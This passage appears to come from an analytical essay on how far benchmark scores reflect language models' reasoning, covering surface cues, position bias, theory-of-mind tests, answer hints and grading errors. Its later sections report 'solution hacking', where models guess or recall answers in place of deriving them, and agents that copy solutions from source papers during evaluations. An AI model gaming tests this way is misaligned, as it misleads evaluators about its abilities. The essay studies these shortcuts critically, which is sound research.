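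Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the question's features. Most of the features were counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words, though some versions used measures of how readable and varied the text was. This method can't follow an argument, so any success must come from surface clues. They trained it on one part of each benchmark, chose the best settings on a second part and measured its accuracy on a third, which avoids the winner's curse.

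The benchmarks offered between two and seven possible answers, so raw accuracy would not have been comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far accuracy exceeds chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the program's accuracy and *P*ₑ is the accuracy that guessing would achieve. A kappa of 0 means the program did no better than guessing, and 1 means it got every answer right. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and 0.6 means 80%.

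Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, from a collection of legal tasks, and on SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about where things are. On some of the others it was close to zero or negative. A program that cannot reason also beats chance on the nine benchmarks, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use these clues by collecting the answers of 44 models from 11 developers. They split each benchmark's test questions into those the simple program got right and those it got wrong, and compared the models' accuracy on the two sets. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the program got right, but after a correction for testing 11 groups of models, the p-values for these four were between 0.059 and 0.089, above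 the usual threshold of 0.05.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive, partly because the predictable questions may be easier. They doubt that explanation, since only some developers' models showed the pattern. But several developers had only two models in the study, tested on five benchmarks, which is too little data to show that their models lacked the pattern.

Another reason for doubt is that the simple program learned its clues from hundreds or thousands of labelled questions in the same benchmark. A language model could use the fact that a certain word usually goes with "yes" in that benchmark only if its training data included the benchmark, if it was shown several exemplars from it, or if the same clue also worked in other tests. The study did not test these possibilities.

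The evidence is better for older models such as BERT, which researchers usually trained on part of a benchmark before testing them on the rest. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Niven and Kao, who found that BERT could answer questions about arguments by detecting "not" and phrases such as "will not". When Niven and Kao rewrote the questions so that these clues no longer helped, accuracy was poor. Pacchiardi and colleagues say a similar experiment would be needed to establish whether newer models depend on the clues in their own study.

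### The position of the right option

Some models also favour an option because of where it appears in the list. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023) moved the correct option to the first or last place on four multiple-choice tests, without changing its text. They tested four openly available models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest models.

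| Test | Options | Alpaca, original order | Alpaca, right option first | Alpaca, right option last | Llama 2, original order | Llama 2, right option first | Llama 2, right option last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 36.2 | 47.9 | 27.0 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 29.6 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 55.2 | 63.6 | 43.5 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
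| PIQA | 2 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 81.3 |

Alpaca's accuracy on Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions, varied by 27 points depending on the position of the right answer. Llama 2's accuracy varied by less than 10 points on every test.

This preference inflates a model's overall score only if test writers put the right answer in the favoured place more often than elsewhere. A model that leans towards the first option gains on questions where that option is right but loses on the others. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the first option does no better than chance.

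Ranaldi and Zanzotto removed the questions whose right answer came first and found that accuracy fell. They infer that the models' preference for the first option had raised the original scores. But accuracy would fall in this test even if the preference had lost the models as many right answers on other questions as it gained them, because the test removes only the questions on which the preference helped. It is therefore safer to say that the position of the right option makes scores unreliable than that it inflates them. Telling the models to think step by step made Llama 2 and Vicuna steadier, but did not help Alpaca and Falcon in the same way.

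### A story the model already knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories, in which a character believes something the child knows is false. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several language models on 40 such stories. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, roughly as many as children of three and a half. GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved about 90%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of seven-year-olds.

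In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label but can't see inside. When asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. For a sentence in which she opens the bag and looks, it gave "popcorn" 100%. It seemed to distinguish the bag's actual contents from what Sam believed was inside.

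In a second type of story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket.

Many psychology books and articles contain stories like these, so a model could have learned how they usually end. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new ones, which prevented the models from recalling the exact text. But the new stories kept the old pattern, and a model could have learned that the character in a story about a misleading label believes the label. It could then have filled in "chocolate" much as the models in AlfWorld filled in the name of a new object.

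Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this by changing a detail in each story so that the usual answer became wrong. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 still gave to that answer. The first figure is for a sentence about what the character believes. The second is for a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, or about where the character will look for the cat.

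| Change to the story | Belief | Eating or searching |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
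| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | 99% | 54% |

These answers are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 was following the pattern of the story, at least in these two cases. A model with a weak understanding of other people's beliefs would probably waver between the two answers, but GPT-3.5 gave the usual answer with nearly the same confidence as before. Ullman also found that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to name the label's contents when Sam read the label at the end of the story, which suggests that the last thing mentioned was part of the cue.

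The exact probabilities are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Ullman first reported that the model completed both sentences wrongly in the transparent bag story, then traced the second error to an accidental double space in his prompt. With a single space, the correct answer, popcorn, was more likely. It is also debatable whether every altered story is a fair control, since several still state that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

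Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. He reasons that if a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with more than 99% success at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the easy answers. This argument is good when the failure fits a specific shortcut, as it does here, but weaker for a single failure that might be a slip, since a person who can multiply may get 213 × 261 wrong too.

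Kosinski had argued from the results that either the models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists give to children are invalid. Ullman rejects both options because people can reasonably consider how a test-taker probably reached its answer. A child who passes has probably not read thousands of false-belief stories, whereas a language model may have.

### How often did the familiar story mislead GPT-4?

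Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, extended Ullman's test to most of Kosinski's stories and to newer models. They also ran 15 models on five other sets of questions about social situations, beliefs and tactless remarks. Some models did very well on individual sets, but none did well on all six. One got 96% on questions about the behaviour of animated shapes, while GPT-4 got only 27% on tactless remarks, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

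On the original stories about a moved object, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions about beliefs correctly. When someone told the character about the move, it still got 83.3% right. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 13 altered stories of each kind on average. But guessing between two possible places would be right about half the time, so to score zero, GPT-4 must have been consistently giving an answer that fitted the original story.

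An older version of GPT-3, davinci-002, got 66.7% right when the containers were transparent and 71.4% right when the object was on the containers. Shapira and colleagues describe the newer models' results as a decline, but the older model may have scored well by always naming the object's real location, without considering anybody's beliefs. That strategy gets these altered stories right and the originals wrong. Newer models did better on the originals, which fits this explanation.

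The prompt may also have encouraged the usual answer. Shapira and colleagues began each prompt with an example from ToMi, another collection of stories about moved objects, to show the models how to reply. If the character in that example held a false belief, the models could have learned the pattern from it as well as from their training.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might fall back on the usual answer, that a character holds a false belief, even when the story rules it out. Writers rarely mention that somebody saw an object and knew where it was, because it makes a dull story. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to assume that every detail matters, including a label that Sam cannot read.

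They conclude that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities but not robust ones, which fits the results. But their stricter rule, that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task, is too demanding, because it would also rule out many adults. On *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of tests, people averaged 86.1% and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, although GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief stories.

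### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski responded that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 stories. He compared the failures to white swans, which do not prove that there are no black ones, and added that no study could prove that a model lacks theory of mind. His argument is a form of the elicitation asymmetry. But the comparison assumes that a correct answer proves theory of mind, as seeing a black swan proves that black swans exist. That is the point in dispute, because a correct answer about Sam doesn't show whether the model considered her beliefs.

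His second response was much better, because he changed the test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), the revised version of the paper, Kosinski paired each original story with three in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn example, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes him. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To pass, a model must say correctly what is in the bag and what Sam will think in all eight stories, for a total of 16 answers.

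These additions rule out some simple shortcuts. A model that always repeats the label fails when Sam looks inside the bag. One that guesses between two options on every prompt would pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

| Model | Original stories | After revising the stories | With true-belief stories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | not stated separately | 75% |

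GPT-3.5's score fell below the average for three-year-olds, so Ullman was right to doubt the original claim about that model. The drop alone doesn't show that most of its earlier successes were false positives, because the new scoring is also much stricter. A model that gets each prompt right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right only about 19% of the time. GPT-3.5 could therefore have scored 20% through scattered slips, but Ullman found confident errors that fit the familiar story, and these don't look like slips.

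GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, whose answers were scored less strictly. It solved 90% of the stories about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first, the model predicted that Sam would know the bag contained popcorn. This prediction weakened when the story mentioned the false label, and the model predicted a false belief with near certainty once the story said that Sam did not look inside. Somebody tracking Sam's beliefs would make the same predictions, but a model that had learned how such stories develop might make them too.

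Kosinski argues that one underlying ability explains the models' performance on both types of story, citing a correlation of 0.98 between their scores on the two types. This is weak evidence, because most of the 11 models solved few tasks or none, while GPT-4 solved many of both types. With scores like these, almost any difference in general ability between the models would produce a high correlation.

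Kosinski's results for GPT-4 are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. Most of Kosinski's added stories state directly why the character's belief is true, for example that Sam opens the bag or that John is in the room when Mark moves the cat. GPT-4 usually handled these. In the stories from Shapira and colleagues that it failed, it had to infer that John would see the cat through the glass. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that models often fail with transparent containers because they miss this inference, so the failure may not be one of reasoning about beliefs. Even so, a model that misses the inference and then gives the usual answer is still relying on the usual story to supply what it did not infer.

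### What later tests add

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, that developers had probably trained newer models to solve theory-of-mind tests. They propose checking for this with a version of the test in which the container is transparent, as both Ullman and Shapira and colleagues had already done. A wrong answer would not identify the cause, because a model could learn the pattern from ordinary text even if nobody trained it on the tests. They also propose a more demanding test, using stories with radically different patterns rather than just new names and objects, because only those would distinguish a general ability from a learned plot.

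High scores can also come from a bias in how a model answers. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. LLaMA2 outperformed people at recognising tactless remarks, which usually requires noticing that the speaker did not know something. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and may have come from a tendency to assume ignorance. GPT-4 could make the inference but did poorly on the same test because it was reluctant to commit to an answer. The two models' ranking on this test was therefore close to the reverse of their apparent abilities.

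More recent papers still disagree:

- Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 performed at the level of adults overall and did better than them at six levels of nesting.
- Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, object that benchmarks do not test whether a model has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They tested GPT-4o for one and concluded that it lacked core features of theory of mind.
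- *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review, cites an earlier study that points the other way. In that study, GPT-4's inferences about what people see, believe and do followed human patterns.

The popcorn story contains a single false belief and no nested ones, so GPT-4's success with nested beliefs makes it less plausible that the model had learned only one plot. But that success doesn't show that it would notice when a box is made of glass, because a model can be good at keeping track of who thinks what and still miss what a character can see. All three papers discuss older models, so they don't settle how the leading models of 2026 reason about beliefs.

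### Hints that state the answer

Researchers can add an answer to a test question to measure how much it helps. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of four sets. AIME contains competition maths, GSM-Hard word problems with awkward numbers, and MATH-500 more advanced maths. In UniADILR, the model has to pick out the statements from which a conclusion follows. None of the sets is multiple-choice, and a list of options would itself have narrowed the search.

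The hint came straight after the problem. In one version, the user reported that a highly respected professor had given the answer. In another, the answer appeared in a line marked as restricted data, with a reminder to a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model. Some hints were correct and others wrong. The wrong hints for maths problems were made by multiplying the right answer by a random number and adding or subtracting another.

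Marioriyad and colleagues measured accuracy only among replies in the required format. The table instead shows the number of right answers out of all 100 problems, calculated from their figures.

| Problems | Model | No hint | Correct, professor | Correct, leaked | Wrong, professor | Wrong, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4o | 17 | 46 | 68 | 17 | 9 |
| AIME | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 67 | 49 | 22 | 22 |
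| GSM-Hard | GPT-4o | 67 | 74 | 77 | 72 | 68 |
| GSM-Hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 84 | 81 | 40 | 65 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 77 | 86 | 89 | 74 | 77 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86 | 89 | 89 | 71 | 67 |
| UniADILR | GPT-4o | 31 | 53 | 69 | 31 | 36 |
| UniADILR | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 75 | 80 | 32 | 27 |

Correct hints helped most where the models did badly without them. With the leaked answers, both models more than doubled their scores on UniADILR, and GPT-4o quadrupled its score on AIME. A tester who saw only the hinted scores would greatly overestimate how well these models reason. The models often used a plainly stated answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

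Gemini's gain on AIME depends heavily on whether accuracy is calculated over all replies or only those in the required format. The published accuracies count only replies in that format, and they rose from 68.5% without a hint to 92.5% with the leaked answer. But the number of such replies fell from 73 to 53, and the number of right answers fell from 50 to 49. If the excluded replies were mostly to problems that Gemini would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest would rise even if the hint had not helped. GPT-4o's gain on AIME doesn't have this problem, because nearly all its replies were valid both with and without the hint.

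A model can also fail to use a hint in its prompt. GPT-4o still missed 32 of the AIME problems when the prompt included the leaked answer. In another version, the professor gave an arithmetic expression with two operations instead of a number. Evaluating the expression should have been much easier than solving an AIME problem, but GPT-4o got only 25 right, compared with 46 when the professor stated the number. So finding a cue in a question doesn't establish that a model used it, and the same problem applies to the words that Pacchiardi and colleagues found.

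Wrong hints help show how much a model relies on what it is told. The wrong professor reduced Gemini's right answers on GSM-Hard from 66 to 40. GPT-4o scored 17 on AIME with or without the wrong professor, but this is harder to interpret because it got most of the problems wrong anyway, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the score. A tester has to count the answers that match the hint to find out how often a model follows wrong hints.

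### Why a hinted score needs a second try without the hint

Testers sometimes add a hint only to the questions a model got wrong, then count how many it now gets right. This overstates the effect of the hint, because the model may get some of those questions right on a second try even without it. The right baseline is the model's score when it is asked the same questions again without the hint.

Suppose a model always solves 40 out of 100 questions, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 20. On the first try it will get about 60 right. The 40 or so it misses will be the 20 it never solves and about 20 that it solves half the time. If the tester asks those 40 again with a hint and the model gets 30 right, the hint added only about 20 correct answers, because the model would have got about 10 right on a second try without it.

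More generally, if *p* is the chance that a model solves a particular question on any one try, the share of missed questions that it will solve on a second try is

mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / mean of (1 − *p*)

In the example, this share is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the model either always solves or always fails each question, the share is zero and the first try is a good enough baseline. If it has a 60% chance on every question, it will solve 60% of the missed ones on a second try. A first-try score of 60% doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, so the tester has to run the questions again.

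Marioriyad and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing scores on all 100 problems with and without the hint. The unhinted run is a fair baseline because they did not choose problems by whether the model had failed them. They also used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. But GPT-4o missed 83 AIME problems without a hint, and anyone counting how many of those it solved with one would need to run the 83 again without the hint as a baseline.

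With repeatable settings, asking the same question again may just produce the same wrong answer, whereas adding any sentence to the prompt can change the reply. A better baseline might therefore add a sentence of similar length that contains no information about the answer. The results with wrong hints give a rough idea of how much this could matter. On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o got 67 problems right without a hint and 72 when the professor's answer was wrong. A wrong answer is very unlikely to have helped it solve five more problems, so the gain of seven when the professor's answer was correct is weak evidence that it used the hint.

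## Does a correct final answer show the reasoning that the problem tests?

A correct final answer does not by itself show that a model did the reasoning a problem tests, because the model may have found the answer by searching, guessing or remembering. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers on hard science problems, depending on the model. But scores can also be too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 250 questions that a leading model had supposedly got wrong, and blamed the question or the grader in 238 cases.

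### How a model can skip the derivation

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Suppose a question asks for the positive solution of *x*² − 7*x* − 18 = 0. A student who knows the quadratic formula can derive the answer, 9, but one who has never seen the formula can also find it by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the equation holds. A program that compares only final answers gives both students full marks. This can happen even without a cue in the question, as long as the answer is short enough to guess and easy enough to check. Test designers prefer short answers because a program can grade them.

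Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and scientific text, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They read its solutions to 100 competition problems, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. About 8% of the right answers came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the share was 30%, though that figure comes from a handful of solutions.

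The form of the question also affects whether a right answer shows sound reasoning. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports a test of 50 problems in which people graded the whole solution. Of all the solutions, 5% had the right answer but a wrong argument. Some problems asked whether something was possible, so a model could correctly say "no" for a bad reason. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, gave four right answers but no correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview gave 30 correct solutions and only two right answers with wrong arguments.

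A model can have the ability that a problem tests and still write a flawed solution. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed solutions of a small model that had learned from final answers alone. In one, the model used a real method but calculated that *x* was −5 instead of 5, which made no difference because the question asked for the absolute value. In another, the model wrote several confusing steps and then suddenly gave the right value with no justification, so the solution contains no method that could have produced the answer.

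A model is more likely to guess the right answer when it gets many attempts. Researchers often report pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts gives the right answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Minerva's medium-sized version scored 84.5% on competition problems with 256 attempts, compared with 43.4% when only its most common answer counted. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems on which only one attempt had succeeded, and estimated that about 30% of those successes had faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that flawed solutions affect pass@*k* more than other measures, and that drawing more samples does not remove them.

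### What counts as solution hacking

Ren and colleagues use the term solution hacking for a solution that reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem tests. The model doesn't have to follow the official solution, because the definition allows any method that experts would accept. They apply it by asking three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
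2. Does the shortcut bypass the ability in question, or is it a legitimate way of using that ability?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be acceptable in one problem and a hack in another, depending on what the problem tests. A model may cite an established theorem as a starting point, but it may not state a formula as "known" if the problem is to derive it. It may try candidate answers if that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

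In one clear case, a physics problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length, which the solver was supposed to derive from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the model hadn't derived it. Another problem asked for the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. That answer was also right, but three small cases can't prove a formula.

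### Is searching for six primes a bypass?

The main mathematical example in the paper is much less convincing. The problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and concluded that the primes must be close to it. It then tested which odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 were prime and multiplied candidate sequences until one gave the right product.

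Ren and colleagues think this meets all three criteria. In their view, the search replaced a derivation from number theory and showed only that the candidate matched the given product.

They are wrong about the third criterion. Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes does. A match therefore proves the answer, as long as the model correctly checked that each factor is prime and multiplied them correctly. The paper's rules allow testing candidates when the method is accepted and the check is conclusive.

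The second criterion is doubtful too. The model used some mathematics to narrow the search. Six numbers whose product is *N* must lie on both sides of the sixth root of *N*, unless they are all equal, and primes near 200,000 are about 12 apart on average. That left 35 odd numbers to test. Ren and colleagues do not describe the derivation they expected instead, and many mathematicians would probably solve the problem the same way.

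The method was sensible, and the solution shows that the model could estimate, narrow a search and recognise a conclusive check. It would bypass the intended reasoning only if the problem were meant to test a particular technique that avoids searching. A problem setter who wants to test that technique can ask for it, or choose a number too large for the search to work.

Reclassifying such cases would not change the overall result much, because numerical searches and enumerations together make up about 11% of the 682 hacked solutions in one breakdown, while guessed formulas and answers make up nearly three quarters. The breakdown is rough, because an earlier version of the automatic judge matched experts' classifications of the shortcuts less than half the time.

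### How often do models take shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues first had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry as hacked or clean. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of the same three models then judged solutions by majority vote, using instructions that the researchers had refined on some of the expert labels. The panel received each problem and solution but not the official answer, and no model judged its own work. The main test covered 3,528 solutions from eleven models.

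The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook-style problems, 28.3% to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The rates rose partly because the researchers left weaker models out of the textbook-style test. When only the strongest current version of each model family is counted, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

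These are percentages of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The definition of solution hacking requires a right answer, and a shortcut to a wrong answer doesn't inflate any score. To measure the inflation, Ren and colleagues use derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA), which counts only right answers without a hack:

DAA = average of *C*(1 − *H*)

For each problem, *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *H* is 1 if the solution is hacked and 0 otherwise. DAA is the average of *C* × (1 − *H*) over all problems, which equals accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that are not hacked. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers as hacked, so its DAA is 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%. The table gives the percentages for seven of the eleven models.

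| Model | Right answers | All solutions flagged | Right answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

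GPT-4.1 took shortcuts most often, but they rarely worked, and removing them lowers its score by only 4.4 points. GPT-5.5 loses 10.1 points when its shortcuts are removed, which puts it behind Kimi K3 and Gemini.

The type of answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the question. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test whose answers are formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that the rate may be lower on PHYBench because a formula is harder to guess than a whole number.

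They also suggest that training encourages shortcuts, because a model rewarded for right final answers always does better to guess and check than to give up. Nobody has tested this in a controlled training experiment, and the trend across versions is mixed. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### How reliable are these rates?

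Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study can't measure how often two experts would disagree about what a problem tests. The six primes suggest they sometimes would.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It found 61% of those the experts considered hacked, and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Because it missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds. But that does not follow from these error rates. If *h* is the true share of hacked solutions, the panel should flag

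0.61*h* + 0.17(1 − *h*)

The panel would flag a smaller share of solutions than the share that were hacked, *h*, only when *h* is above about 30%. If 10% were hacked, it would flag about 21%. The panel can't have wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions on every test, since it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to common problems. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the sample used to measure the error rates, so those rates don't carry over directly to the other tests.

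A second calculation in the paper is better evidence of undercounting. Ren and colleagues calculated how often experts found a hack in solutions that an earlier judge had flagged and in those it had not, then applied each rate to the corresponding group in the larger test. For the three strongest models in the original study, this raised the estimated hack rates from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. However, these estimates include hacks in solutions with wrong answers, which don't inflate a score.

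The panel flagged a solution by one of its own members only if both other members agreed, while for other models two votes out of three were enough. This probably makes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 look better in the table than they should. The grading also accepted any number within 5% of the official answer, which makes rough guesses more likely to be marked correct. For example, a model that answered 979 when the right number was 981 would get full credit.

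### When the agent can look up the solution

Agents have more ways to succeed without the ability being tested, because they can use tools. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to look for evidence that the test had left a shortcut open, that the agent had used it, and that it had affected the score. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, 94% of the runs the model flagged were real cases, and it found 76% of the real cases.

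The audit flagged 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks. In most of these, the agent found the paper the task was based on and copied its solution. The audit also flagged 24 of 36 successful runs (66.7%) on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. In every other set, it flagged less than 22% of runs, and in five sets it flagged none. These lower figures aren't reliable estimates of how common shortcuts are, because five of the sets contained only runs that already looked suspicious.

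The two high percentages measure different things. The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks that left a shortcut open, whether or not the agent used it. In two of the four AutoLab cases that Shao and colleagues describe in detail, the agent did the work properly.

They also report that removing access to the source lowered the Frontier Science score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 0.447 is exactly the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Rerunning the same tasks with the source blocked would have given stronger evidence, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. For example, an agent that searches persistently may also work more carefully. Copying was associated with high scores, but the gap may overstate how much the agents would have lost without the source.

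Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but it is not the same as deriving the result. Other errors don't depend on the agent's methods. In one case, the scoring program gave full marks to an agent that submitted an empty file.

### When the test is wrong and the model is right

Scoring errors can also hide a model's ability. Ansari and colleagues examined six physics benchmarks with a team of faculty members, graduate students and other researchers. For each apparent mistake they reviewed, the team decided whether the model, the grader or the question was wrong.

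In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. This equals the official answer, √6*P*/18, but the grading program gave no credit. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving distance or timing data. The model replied that nobody could determine the answer, and the grader marked it wrong because the official answer was 33 nanoseconds.

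On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate run, and removed the faulty ones. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, which cover advanced research topics, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had succeeded, and repaired faulty ones where they could. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after these corrections.

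| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
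| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

The scores before and after come from different sets of questions, which matters most on HLE-Physics. The experts removed 86 questions, all of which Sol had failed in the separate run. If Sol had also failed all 86 in the original test, removing them would by itself have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%, more than the 78.7% it reached. The higher score is therefore fair only if those questions were faulty.

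The experts' judgments were fairly consistent. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 failed questions from the first four benchmarks and disagreed on 56, or 28.6%. In 34 of those cases they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader, so they disagreed about whether the model was at fault in just 22 cases, or 11%. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have made them more likely to agree.

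CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence, because the experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed only one, and the grading method stayed the same. Sol's score still rose by 26 points. A repair could make a question easier, but the printed examples mostly add information that the question needs to have a single answer. One CritPt question, for instance, asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions applied, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

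The CritPt scores are harder to compare. The official solutions are secret, so the experts wrote their own, and they had time for only 56 of the 70 challenges. Even before they repaired any questions, Sol scored 82.6% on those 56. Anthropic separately corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

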